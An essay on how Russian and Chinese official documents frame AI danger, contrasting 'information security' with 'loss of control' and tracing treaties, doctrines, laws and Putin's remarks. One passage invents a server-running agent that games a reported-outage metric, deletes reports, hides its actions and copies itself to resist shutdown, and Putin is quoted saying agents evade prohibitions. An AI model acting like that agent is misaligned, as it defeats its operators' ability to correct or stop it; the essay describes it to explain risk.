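# How Russia and China define AI danger, and the prospects for shared safety norms

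## What do "information security" and "loss of control" mean here?

Russia and China both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Their official documents deal mostly with dangers to the state: foreigners could use AI to change what citizens believe, the country could come to depend on foreign chips and models, and rival armed forces could pull ahead. Officials in both countries discuss much of this as "information security". Many AI researchers, including Chinese researchers, worry about a different danger, usually called "loss of control", in which a very capable AI system might act against its developers' intentions and nobody could correct or stop it.

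A government can worry about both information security and loss of control, but the two call for different remedies. A diplomat who wants common rules on AI has to know which one the other side is talking about, and the vocabulary makes this needlessly hard to work out.

### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means that a thing does no harm by accident, and "security" that nobody can attack it. Russian and Chinese each have one everyday word for both. The online dictionary OpenRussian translates *bezopasnost* as "safety, security", and its examples include both a bus driver's duty to passengers and the US Department of Homeland Security. Chinese *anquan* is just as broad. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), gives the example of the AI Safety Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute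 in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. The two names are the same in ordinary Chinese.

Zhao, of Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, borrows a rule of thumb from the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this rule, safety is about the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security the harm the surroundings do to the system.

For years Chinese leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". An English reader who sees this translated as "safe, reliable and controllable" will probably think of AI escaping human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concludes from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

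Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, taking *anquan* to mean "security" when it means "safety." In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the clause comes after food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on public emergencies, while the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. "Safety" is the better translation here, though no single rule works for every text.

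English is not much clearer about the difference between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, an international panel's survey of the science, counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem.

Chinese and Russian can both distinguish safety from security, and negotiators can agree on terms for each if they want to. The five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep a joint glossary in English, Chinese, French and Russian (P5, 2022), and China coordinated the work on its first edition. Nuclear safety is *he anquan* in Chinese and *yadernaya bezopasnost* in Russian. Nuclear security is *he anbao* in Chinese, while the Russian term adds the word "physical". Zhao wants Chinese computer scientists to adopt *anbao* for security too. The first edition of the glossary took about three years, however, and the glossary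 has no legal status.

### Information security

Western engineers use "information security", and more often "cybersecurity", to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of networks and data, so that outsiders cannot read them, alter them or knock them offline. Russian and Chinese officials also include protecting society from harmful content and foreign influence. Wilde and Sherman (2023) explain in *No Water's Edge* that a breach in the Russian sense may be either a defeated firewall or an undesirable piece of information. Russia took this broader view in its first Information Security Doctrine, in 2000.

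In *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, McKune (2015) traces the diplomatic history to a Russian resolution at the UN in 1998 and a set of proposed principles in 1999. The principles made no progress at the UN but fared much better in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a regional security body that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001.

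The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* (2009), a treaty in force that its members signed in Yekaterinburg, defines information security as the protection of individuals, society and the state, and their interests, from "threats, destructive and other negative impacts in the information space". That space includes cables and computers, and also whatever affects "individual and social consciousness". The treaty defines "information war" as a confrontation between states that can involve damaging an opponent's computer systems, "undermining political, economic and social systems, psychologically manipulating masses of the population", or pushing a government into decisions that suit its enemy.

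The Shanghai Cooperation Organization members listed six threats:

1. information weapons and information war;
2. information terrorism;
3. cybercrime;
4. a state's use of its dominant position in the information space against other states;
5. content that harms another state's political and economic systems or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment";
6. natural and man-made dangers to information infrastructure.

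The fourth and fifth of these matter most for AI. An annex describes the fourth as monopolies on hardware and software, obstruction of other countries' access to technology, and hidden functions in exported equipment. Governments now cite similar concerns to argue for sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and hardware a state controls without depending on foreigners. The fifth covers, among other things, material "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state", but the treaty contains no test for telling distortion from criticism.

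In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea back to the UN as a voluntary code of conduct. Signatories would have promised to help curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". The proposal did not win enough support. The United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015) contains a revised code from all six SCO states. McKune's line-by-line comparison shows that the revision dropped the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment. The clause on curbing information now covered incitement to terrorism, separatism or extremism, and to ethnic, racial or religious hatred. Political stability moved to a separate pledge not to interfere in other states' internal affairs. The old code had made free expression online subject to national law, and the new one cited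 the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights instead.

McKune doubts that these were real concessions, because the sponsors quoted mainly the part of the Covenant that permits restrictions. The treaty that Russia and China signed with each other on 8 May 2015, four months after the letter, supports her view. The draft is attached to the Russian government's order approving it for signature, *О подписании Соглашения между Правительством Российской Федерации и Правительством Китайской Народной Республики* (2015). It returns to the old wording, listing harm to the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" of other states as one of six main threats. The softer text was therefore probably meant for the UN audience. It did little to persuade that audience, since a United Nations group of government experts only "noted" the revised code that year.

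In the bilateral treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's information resources, including by computer attack, and some commentators called this a nonaggression pact. Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*, thought this was an overstatement because the treaty used loose phrases such as "unsanctioned interference" and both countries did a lot of hacking, some of it against each other. She was more impressed by the practical commitments, such as contact points and two rounds of consultations a year.

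The annex to the draft has a separate entry for "information protection", which means keeping information intact, confidential and available. The drafters therefore knew the Western concept of information security but used a narrower term for it.

None of these texts mentions AI, but they can easily be applied to it. A foreign chatbot that gives unwelcome answers about a country's politics is harmful content, and relying on imported models exposes a country to somebody else's dominance. The texts are harder to apply to an AI system that goes wrong by itself, because all six threats in the 2015 draft involve somebody using technology for hostile or criminal ends. The 2009 list did include one threat that didn't require a hostile actor, natural and man-made dangers to infrastructure, but the 2015 list has no equivalent.

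### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This can happen without an attack, and the system need not be conscious or malicious. The argument that this could happen has four steps, which are easiest to see in an invented example.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to run its servers.

- **A capable system.** The agent can write code, make plans with many stages and find flaws in software better than the staff can.
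- **A goal its makers did not intend.** The company wanted few outages, but it rewarded the agent in training for few *reported* outages, because reports are easy to count. The agent has learned to keep the reports down.
- **The ability to act.** It has administrator rights, so it can delete the reports. An agent with the same goal and no access could only give bad advice.
- **Failed correction.** The engineers find out late, or not at all. When they try to retrain the agent or shut it down, it hides what it is doing or has already copied itself to other machines, since a stopped agent keeps no reports down.

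All four steps have to happen, so safety proposals can target any of them through limits on capability, better training, fewer permissions, or a reliable off switch. Researchers disagree about how likely the whole chain is. The last step separates loss of control from an ordinary malfunction, since people routinely repair faulty software.

Chinese technical documents contain this idea too. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's main AI standards body, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre released in September 2025. The framework recommends leaving the final decision to humans at critical stages and using "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. These measures mostly address the fourth step.

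But the English phrase "loss of control" can also mislead. The same framework applies it to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is that terrorists could get that knowledge from an AI model. This is misuse, because the model does what its user asks and the danger comes from the user.

### How much each kind of source proves

Claims about what Moscow or Beijing thinks of AI rest on very unequal evidence. In falling order of authority:

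| Kind of source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decree, law or treaty | The official list of threats; what the state has bound itself or its companies to do | That agencies comply, or that a given operation followed from a given clause |
| Leader's speech | Which concerns the leader endorses, and the words officials will repeat | Budgets, deadlines or enforcement |
| Party journal or newspaper (China) | The line the leadership wants officials to learn | That anyone has taken a decision |
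| Standards document | What regulators and their experts think companies can test; often a preview of binding rules | How leaders rank the risks it lists |
| Ministry statement | The position of that ministry, often for a foreign audience | The view of the top leadership or of rival ministries |
| Military journal | What officers debate and fear | Orders, or weapons in service |
| Individual scholar | The arguments in circulation | Policy, unless a higher source takes the argument up |

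Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, stresses that a Russian doctrine is a "system of official views" that a president approves by decree. It guides later laws and programmes but does not work like a criminal code or a military order. A hacking operation that matches a paragraph of the doctrine does not prove that the paragraph caused it.

Low-ranking documents can also be useful, because their ideas sometimes reach higher-ranking ones. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry published ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan calls this soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Two years later Xi Jinping included nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Technical standards can take effect more quickly. Sheehan and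 Singer report that TC260 drafted a plan for such standards four months after the framework's first version, and that some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

Scholars matter more in China than their place at the bottom suggests, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from AI that can improve itself, has also led a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that many such warnings come from speeches in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere and not meant for foreign consumption, but it is no evidence that the state agrees with them.

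The ranking also helps with a disagreement among China specialists. Sheehan told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, that the party had begun to use "AI safety" in something closer to the Western sense. Alex Colville, a researcher there, disagreed in July 2025, citing the standards that models must meet before legal launch in China. They require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Sheehan and Colville rely on documents of different weight. Sheehan cites a plenum decision and commentary on it, which show where attention is going. Colville cites tests that companies have to pass, and Sheehan and Singer themselves accept that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules. Colville's account is therefore the more accurate one of what China enforced in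 2025.

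## Which AI dangers does Russian doctrine name?

Russian strategy documents name two AI dangers most clearly: AI can spread content the state has banned, and Russia can come to depend on AI that foreigners make and control. Both worries come from the older idea of information security, and the government's main remedy for both is Russian models under Russian law.

### The doctrine, the security strategy and the AI strategy

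President Vladimir Putin approved the current Information Security Doctrine in December 2016. Kamusella connects it with several shocks to the Kremlin: the Russian protests of 2011–12, the Arab Spring, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and the Ukrainian revolution of 2013–14. The doctrine says that foreign states use information technology, including psychological influence on the population, against Russia's sovereignty, stability and territorial integrity. It also names as dangers extremists, terrorists, and Russia's reliance on foreign products because its own electronics and software companies could not compete.

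To counter these threats, the doctrine calls on the state to build up its own technology industry, protect critical networks, explain its policies to Russians and foreigners, and seek international law that protects its sovereignty. It also calls on the armed forces to prepare for "information confrontation", a contest that combines hacking with psychological influence. The doctrine is six years older than ChatGPT, so officials have had to stretch its categories slightly to cover chatbots.

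The 2021 National Security Strategy left the doctrine in place and made information security a strategic priority. The threats it lists include foreign intelligence services, cyberattacks, reliance on foreign technology, and outside control over communications infrastructure. It also lists the distortion of historical facts, which matters for AI because people ask chatbots about history. A foreign model that calls the annexation of Crimea illegal could easily fall under this heading. The strategy calls for giving priority to Russian technologies and making the Russian part of the internet able to withstand control from abroad.

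Putin approved a separate national AI strategy in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. It is largely a development plan, under which Russia should join the leading AI powers by 2030, use AI in fields such as healthcare and transport, and train many more specialists. But it also covers security. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, point out that the amended text presents AI as a tool for spreading "prohibited information", a danger that comes from whoever uses the tool. Volodymyr Solovian, in the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin's Information Warfare*, quotes the strategy's goal of independence in AI through the "predominant use of domestic AI technologies and solutions", which treats foreign suppliers as the danger. The Center is Ukrainian and openly hostile to the Kremlin, but Solovian is quoting a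 public document here.

All these threats start with people, such as foreign officials, terrorists, suppliers or users. Putin has also raised a different kind of worry, that AI could endanger humanity in a way comparable to nuclear technology.

### The new doctrine is still a draft

Russia's Security Council, a body of top officials under the president, is rewriting the 2016 doctrine. The work seems to have begun by 2025, since *Цифровой суверенитет как основа национальной безопасности РФ*, by Moscow State University student Gendugova (2026), cites a press report about it from that year. Most of what outsiders know about the new text comes from Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the Council's secretary, who described it at the Infoforum-2026 conference in early 2026.

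According to Gribkov, the purpose of information security under the draft is to strengthen sovereignty. A sovereign state, in this definition, can build, run and secure its own information infrastructure, and use its information resources in domestic and foreign policy as its interests require. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported his remarks in *Russia considers email, smartphones, and satellite internet to be "security threats"*. Gribkov also described ordinary Western products as instruments of "destructive" influence on Russia.

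There is very little on AI. A think tank's summary of the speech, the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia’s digital sovereignty doctrine*, mentions a plan for state control over digital systems, including AI, from their creation until they start operating. The plan would go further than shutting out foreign products, because it would also cover Russian developers.

*The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) comes from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, a country at war with Russia. It agrees with the other reports about Western devices and about more state oversight of AI. It also makes its own forecasts, for example that Russians may soon be able to open only websites on an approved "white list". The reports of Gribkov's speech contain nothing similar, so these forecasts are not evidence of what is in the draft.

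Later official statements do not suggest that Putin has signed the new doctrine. On 10 July 2026 he and the Security Council discussed threats from new information technologies. The Kremlin's brief notice of the meeting, *Совещание с членами Совета Безопасности* (2026), does not mention a doctrine. On 14 October he told another meeting that Russia needed better ways to assess risks, monitor its dependence on external platforms and respond to cyberattacks. Latukhina's report on the speech in the state newspaper *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, *Путин: Киберугрозы выходят на новый уровень* (2026), does not mention a new doctrine either. Kamusella's survey, which runs to 21 August, counts only the doctrines of 2000 and 2016. The 2016 text is therefore most probably still in force.

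The Information Security Doctrine can be confused with a separate draft doctrine on fighting crime that involves information and communications technology. *Опубликован проект доктрины по борьбе с киберпреступностью* (Kapranov, 2026) describes the draft, which the digital ministry opened to public discussion in July 2026 and which would run until 2035.

### Why a foreign chatbot counts as a threat

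In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin compared ChatGPT with GigaChat, a chatbot from the half-state-owned bank Sber. The two, he told an international forum, represent "fundamentally divergent worldviews – a different understanding of good and evil". Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, quotes him in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026). She thinks that he was putting briefly what Russian military writers have argued at length. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

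1. People increasingly ask an AI model where they once searched the web or opened a book. The model then decides what they read, in what words and with what left out.
2. Developers choose the training data and decide which answers are acceptable. The answers therefore carry some of the developers' values.
3. Someone who reads thousands of these answers gradually comes to find the values normal, and may come to see history and their own country differently.
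4. Shared values are what allow a society to act together in a crisis. A foreigner who can change them can weaken the state without attacking it.
5. Russian officials cannot correct a model that an American company trains and runs. They have to keep it out, or give people a Russian one instead.

The claim about crises makes a cultural complaint a matter for the security services, and it has been official policy for some time. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine lists, as a military threat, information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among the young. Varfolomeeva traces the idea to December 2011, when tens of thousands protested against election fraud on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square. Many were young and had organised through social media. In her account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of bringing down governments.

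Solovian reports that researchers at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, similarly suspect the West of wanting to use AI to change how the Russian public thinks, bias it against the government's actions and impair its decisions.

The first part of the argument is reasonable. Developers do decide what a model refuses to answer and how it handles disputed subjects, and people outside the Russian government also have reason to care who makes those decisions. The part about belief is much weaker, because Varfolomeeva cites no evidence that ChatGPT has changed what Russians think. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its answers. Solovian cites a study in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots, most of them American, for narratives that pro-government Russian sites had planted online. The chatbots relied on fake news sites in about a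 third of cases.

Russian doctrine also usually infers hostile intent from influence. A model can have a Californian view of the world because Californians built it, without anyone having planned to weaken Russia. The argument does not depend on hostile intent, since the state could lose its hold on public opinion either way.

Russian operators have themselves used a foreign chatbot for influence. Varfolomeeva reports that OpenAI found a network connected with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging operation, using ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. This may have made the danger seem more real in Moscow. But using a chatbot to write propaganda is different from building a slant into one, and only the second would justify the fear Mishustin expressed.

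Varfolomeeva argues more broadly that Russia's restrictions on AI grew out of military doctrine. Her evidence is mostly that the two use similar vocabulary, and she accepts that separate institutions may have reached the same ideas without central coordination. She also writes that the generals had their doctrine before large language models existed. That is true of the 2014 doctrine, but the journal articles she relies on date from 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Mishustin's remark is better evidence of policy because he heads the government.

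### From traditional values to AI law

Varfolomeeva describes the Kremlin's "traditional values" as a mixture of Orthodox Christianity, a strong state, social conservatism and opposition to the West. Putin's government made them central to state ideology in 2012, and they now appear in AI law.

Russia still had no major law on AI in early 2025, when Ignatov and Kerimi finished their study. A 2024 law required AI developers to insure against harm from their products, and members of the ruling party, United Russia, had reportedly been drafting a bill on developers' duties and AI-assisted fraud since 2023. Both dealt with ordinary consumer protection. In 2025 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, set up a working group to prepare broader rules. Ignatov and Kerimi predicted that the group's rules would put security ahead of commercial interests.

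Internet law was moving the same way. New rules in 2025 penalised deliberately searching for extremist material and advertising tools for getting round state blocks. Earlier rules had mainly concerned people who published material, rather than those who looked for it. Neither new rule is specifically about AI, but the one on searching is relevant to chatbots because people use them to look for information.

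Two measures followed in 2026:

- **March.** Russia proposed restrictions on foreign AI systems, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on the ground that they threatened traditional values.
- **July.** Federal Law No. 243-FZ, dated 26 July, created legal categories for "sovereign" and "national" large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 September.

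The March proposal would keep foreign models out, while the July law favours Russian ones. Kamusella reports that the law lets the government support approved models, open state data to them, and decide in which cases people must use them. The law also links AI development to technological independence, state security and traditional values.

The government's power to make people use particular models is probably the most important part of the law. It guarantees the developers a market, and depending on which cases the government chooses, many Russians could have to get information they need through a state-approved model. Kamusella expects the law to extend information security from networks and content to the behaviour of models, though he labels this a projection.

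Engineers can't check an AI system against traditional values until someone turns those values into a test, as Chinese regulators have done with "core socialist values". How strict the Russian equivalent becomes will depend on the detailed rules and who writes them.

### The security agencies' share of power

Ignatov works at the Russian Presidential Academy in Moscow, a state institution, and Kerimi at the Technical University of Munich. They wanted to know how far Russia has securitised AI, meaning how far officials present AI as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional powers.

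Ignatov and Kerimi combined two tools for this. One is a checklist by the legal scholar Luca Belli of eight things a country needs to understand, develop and regulate AI for itself: data governance, algorithmic governance, computing capacity, connectivity, reliable electricity, a digitally literate population, cybersecurity and suitable regulation. For each item, they asked whether Russia had a strategy, a regulator and funding, which companies mattered, and what Russia was doing abroad.

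The other tool is the securitisation theory of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School. In Ignatov and Kerimi's version, securitisation is complete once the state has told the public that something valuable is under threat, demanded extraordinary measures to protect it, and justified breaking established rules to do so. Their example from outside Russia is the American "war on terror", in which the attacks of September 2001 became the reason for a large expansion of presidential power.

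Ignatov and Kerimi found that only algorithmic governance and regulation had not yet gone through the whole process in early 2025, and they expected both to do so. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, helps run data and cybersecurity policy and protects critical infrastructure. Roskomnadzor, nominally the media and communications supervisor, is also deeply involved in data governance. Ignatov and Kerimi conclude that both agencies influence AI well beyond their basic duties.

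The companies are in no position to resist the state, which owns half of Sber and has indirect influence over the search company Yandex and the social network VK through owners with ties to the government. By law, security agencies need a court's permission to see users' data, but independent Russian media have often reported that firms such as VK hand it over after a phone call.

Those telephone calls fit the theory's last condition well, because officials are bypassing a legal rule, though the evidence for the calls comes from press reports. Other parts of the study fit less well. On electricity, Ignatov and Kerimi can cite a 2019 Energy Security Doctrine. On digital literacy, they describe training targets and a shortage of skilled workers, which many countries have, but no exceptional powers. Their finding about the FSB and Roskomnadzor is therefore better supported than their finding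 that six of the eight areas are fully securitised. Their forecast about regulation has held up so far, since the July 2026 law mentions both state security and traditional values.

### Regime security, or sanctions and scarce chips?

Wilde and Sherman argue that Russian leaders use information policy, abroad as well as at home, chiefly to protect their own hold on power. In their view, the "information war" with the West is as much a counterinsurgency against the regime's own citizens as a campaign against foreigners.

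Their evidence goes back to the tsar's secret police, who assumed that foreign plots lay behind trouble at home. In 1937 *Pravda* told its readers that machines do not break down on their own and that "someone's hand is hidden behind these events". In the 1970s the KGB mounted at least twenty operations against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, because its chairman feared what the writer might stir up inside the Soviet Union. The 2000 Information Security Doctrine states that the manipulation of information could destabilise society and politics.

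Wilde and Sherman also borrow a point from the American diplomat George Kennan, who argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders both believed in a foreign enemy and needed one to justify dictatorship. This makes their thesis hard to test, because a sincere fear and a convenient excuse can lead to the same law. But they published in January 2023, before the AI laws, so those laws are at least new evidence. The obvious rival explanation is that Russia wants its own AI for economic reasons, because others might cut it off.

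Russia has good reason to worry about its supply of computing hardware and specialists. Foreign companies such as Taiwan's TSMC make most Russian-designed processors, and sanctions have made hardware even harder to get. Ignatov and Kerimi count six Russian machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, with the fastest ranked 75th. The digital ministry reported that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and only 10,000 came back, though other estimates of the outflow are much lower.

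Money is also short, although the published figures are confusing. Ignatov and Kerimi put the federal AI programme at 1.145 trillion roubles for 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 5.2 billion roubles they give for state AI investment in 2024, or with the 7.7 billion Solovian gives for the federal AI project in 2025. Ignatov and Kerimi's source for the larger figure is an article on digital spending in the draft budget, so that figure probably covers far more than AI, and the smaller sums are more believable.

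Russian doctrine has also long reflected economic fears. Wilde and Sherman's summary of the 2000 doctrine includes other powers' growing technological lead and attempts to push Russia out of information markets. That same year, Putin warned that Russia risked becoming a third world country.

The two explanations imply different policies. A government that worried only about being cut off would spend heavily on chips and research but care little about what chatbots say about Crimea. If its only worry were its own survival, it would police what chatbots say and buy its chips wherever it could.

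Russia has a programme to replace imported electronics and eventually make advanced 5-nanometre chips at home. Yet the budget for applied research was due to fall from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026, while military spending rose. Russia also still buys foreign hardware when it can get it. According to a Bloomberg report that Solovian cites, an Indian company shipped 1,111 Dell servers with Nvidia AI processors to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million.

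So the state tolerates foreign chips while it moves to restrict foreign chatbots. This supports Wilde and Sherman's view only somewhat, because Russia has substitutes for ChatGPT but none for Nvidia's chips. The requirement about traditional values is stronger evidence, because a shortage of processors can't explain why a model's answers about family, faith and the state must conform to those values.

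Regime security therefore seems to better explain Russia's rules on what AI may say, while sanctions and scarcity seem to better explain most of its industrial policy. Domestic models address both concerns, which is probably why they have become the centre of the programme. Putin calls the aim "sovereign artificial intelligence". So far Russia has its own models and considerable control over its data, but its AI hardware is still largely foreign.

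## Do Russian officials and scholars fear losing control of AI?

Some do, but the evidence is limited, consisting mainly of one clause in a voluntary ethics code from 2021, a short passage in the national AI strategy, and a few remarks by Putin, the clearest from November 2026. Russian officials talk much more about foreigners controlling AI than about humans losing control of it.

### The 2021 ethics code

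In December 2020 Putin called for a moral code for AI. The AI Alliance, a group of large Russian companies, wrote one with the government's Analytical Center and the economic development ministry, according to the state news agency TASS. Sberbank, Yandex, VK, the state nuclear company Rosatom and others signed it in October 2021.

Clause 2.9 of the *AI Ethics Code* is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs a better version of itself, which does the same in turn, so that its abilities could grow faster than people can check them. The code encourages companies to work together to find out how people might build "universal" AI and to prevent the threats it could carry. It also places questions about the use of such AI under state control. The English version calls these systems "general", while the Russian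 original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, calls them "strong". Both words refer to AI that can do many kinds of task instead of one.

It was unusual for companies and a government to sign this a year before ChatGPT came out. But the clause requires very little of them. Self-improvement appears only in the heading, with no test for it and no duty to stop. The state is to control the *use* of strong AI, although a self-improving system could become dangerous while its developers were still building it. The code also covers only civilian AI, so it places no limits on the armed forces.

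Under clause 3.1, people should be able to cancel or prevent an AI system's important decisions "where it is reasonably applicable". Ludmila Bogatyreva, who headed digital work at the Polylog agency, objected to that phrase in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions* (August 2022) because nobody had set criteria for what was reasonable. Clause 2.4 is stricter and prohibits AI capable of "purposefully causing harm" to people, property or the environment. That would cover a weapon, but probably not the hypothetical server agent that hid outages, since harm was never its purpose.

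Over 900 organisations had signed the code by 2025, according to *From Principles to Practice*, an article promoting it. Signatories are supposed to appoint an ethics officer. The number of signatories gives some indication of the code's reach but doesn't measure compliance. Olga Savvina of RUDN University in Moscow, in *Этические кодексы разработки и использования ИИ* (2025), treats putting such codes into practice as a distinct problem.

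### Strong AI as a goal

Russia's national AI strategy treats strong AI mostly as something to achieve. The original 2019 text, the President of the Russian Federation's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, lists it among the aims of "promising" AI methods. The text describes a system that could solve different problems, think and adapt much as a person does, and calls building one a difficult scientific problem. It adds that success could bring negative consequences as well as benefits, but it attributes the harm to the social and technological changes that come with AI. It does not describe a system that people would be unable to stop.

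Some of the code's signatories are trying to build strong AI. ITMO, a technical university in St Petersburg, announced when it signed that it was already working on strong AI for complex creative tasks. This is a looser use of the term than in clause 2.9, since a program can write decent music without being able to improve itself. ITMO also gave the safe use of such technology as a reason for having the code. These documents devote much less space to worries about strong AI than to the ambition to build it, though the two are compatible.

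### What Putin has said

Putin speaks most years at AI Journey, a Moscow conference that is largely a showcase for its organiser, the bank Sber. The President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) opens with his tour of Sber's generative AI products. In 2025 the company showed him a humanoid robot, and he linked the growth of nuclear power to Russia's AI computing, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. He spoke mainly about competition that year, telling the audience that leading countries were competing for "their own fundamental language models", in the words of TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. A bank's product show is an unlikely place to discuss catastrophe, so a lack of warnings there is weak evidence about what he believes.

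Putin went further on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, an annual gathering of Russian and foreign experts. Zamakhina's report in *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), concentrates on his warning about "digital totalitarianism", in which somebody tunes algorithms to make everyone think alike. That danger comes from the person doing the tuning, but Putin also mentioned military uses of AI and, closer to loss of control, a recorded case of an AI system making a decision by itself.

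At the same meeting, Putin called AI a tool in human hands, "at least as of today", and insisted that people must make the final decision. He also compared AI with the brain, as Ilina reports in *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ* (2026). By the estimates he cited, AI has about 5 trillion connections and the human cortex about 1,000 trillion, although AI has more knowledge at hand and answers faster. The number of connections is a poor guide to what a system can do, so the comparison offers little reassurance, and Putin did not seem much reassured by it either. According to the news site Life.ru in *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on international rules in advance because AI is developing too quickly for anyone to predict the consequences.

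Putin made the clearest statement at AI Journey on 26 November, when he proposed limiting the powers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and specifying which steps they may not take without human control. He added that agents were becoming "smarter and more cunning" and were trying to get round certain prohibitions. Life.ru's *Путин призвал установить ограничения на самостоятельные действия ИИ-агентов* (2026) quotes the whole passage. Earlier that day, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported his view that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy".

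Here the AI system itself breaks the rules, so the danger does not depend on a foreign enemy or a malicious user. Putin proposed limiting what agents are permitted to do, which AI safety researchers also recommend. As he partly acknowledged, this would not be enough on its own, because an agent that gets around other prohibitions may get around these limits too.

But the remark was an aside. In the state broadcaster's account, Balakirev's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026), Putin made it while discussing how AI could help conclude and carry out business deals. He did not mention extinction, or systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and he had just argued against excessive restrictions on AI.

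Most of the dangers in the speech were familiar ones:

- **Misuse and error.** AI can multiply people's mistakes and their ill intent, and incidents involving AI have increased several times over, RIA Novosti quotes him as saying. His example, in Rutkovskaya's report for Vesti (2026), was a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks that specialists call "black October".
- **Foreign control.** Outsiders might "press a button" and stop Russian systems from working, or secretly use the software for their own ends. Putin recalled how foreign "partners" had simply left Russia and put its companies in difficulty. The business daily Kommersant (2026) carried these remarks.
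- **Foreign values.** A model trained on other people's values, Putin argued, quietly passes them on to millions of users.

The second and third dangers are about monopoly, and Putin's answer to both is Russian models. These would do nothing about a cunning agent, since one trained in Moscow could get round prohibitions as easily as one trained in California. *Путин: ИИ-агенты уже формируют «агентную экономику»* (2026), from the technology publisher Open Systems, reports his demand that Russia itself control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models. The demand could apply to monopoly or to cunning agents, and the Russian word again leaves open whether he meant safety or security. Putin also proposed updating the national AI strategy, which would turn his aside about agents into policy if the update included limits on them.

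Like Putin, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, used strong language that day. He saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI, according to a headline at the business outlet RBC (2026). His warning was religious and is not evidence about how AI systems behave, but it suggests that Russians close to the state can talk about AI and catastrophe in public.

### Russia at the UN Security Council

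When the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject at all. He wanted experts to study it first, possibly for several years, in the specialised forums already doing so.

Polyanskiy's objection shows that Russia did not treat loss of control as an emergency for the Council in 2023. It is much weaker evidence of what Russian officials thought about the risk itself, because a diplomat can think AI is dangerous and still take that position. Russia has a veto in the Council, but so do the United States, Britain and France, and Moscow may have had tactical reasons for preferring another forum.

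### What the scholars write

Alexei Semenov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes current events in AI as a "singularity" in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* (2023), published in the Academy's journal. The word usually means a point past which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Semenov reviews the main public documents expressing concern about AI, but his own approach is more hopeful. He presents information technology as a series of revolutions that extend the human personality, with AI as the latest. On this view the machine becomes part of the person, which makes a contest between the two harder to imagine.

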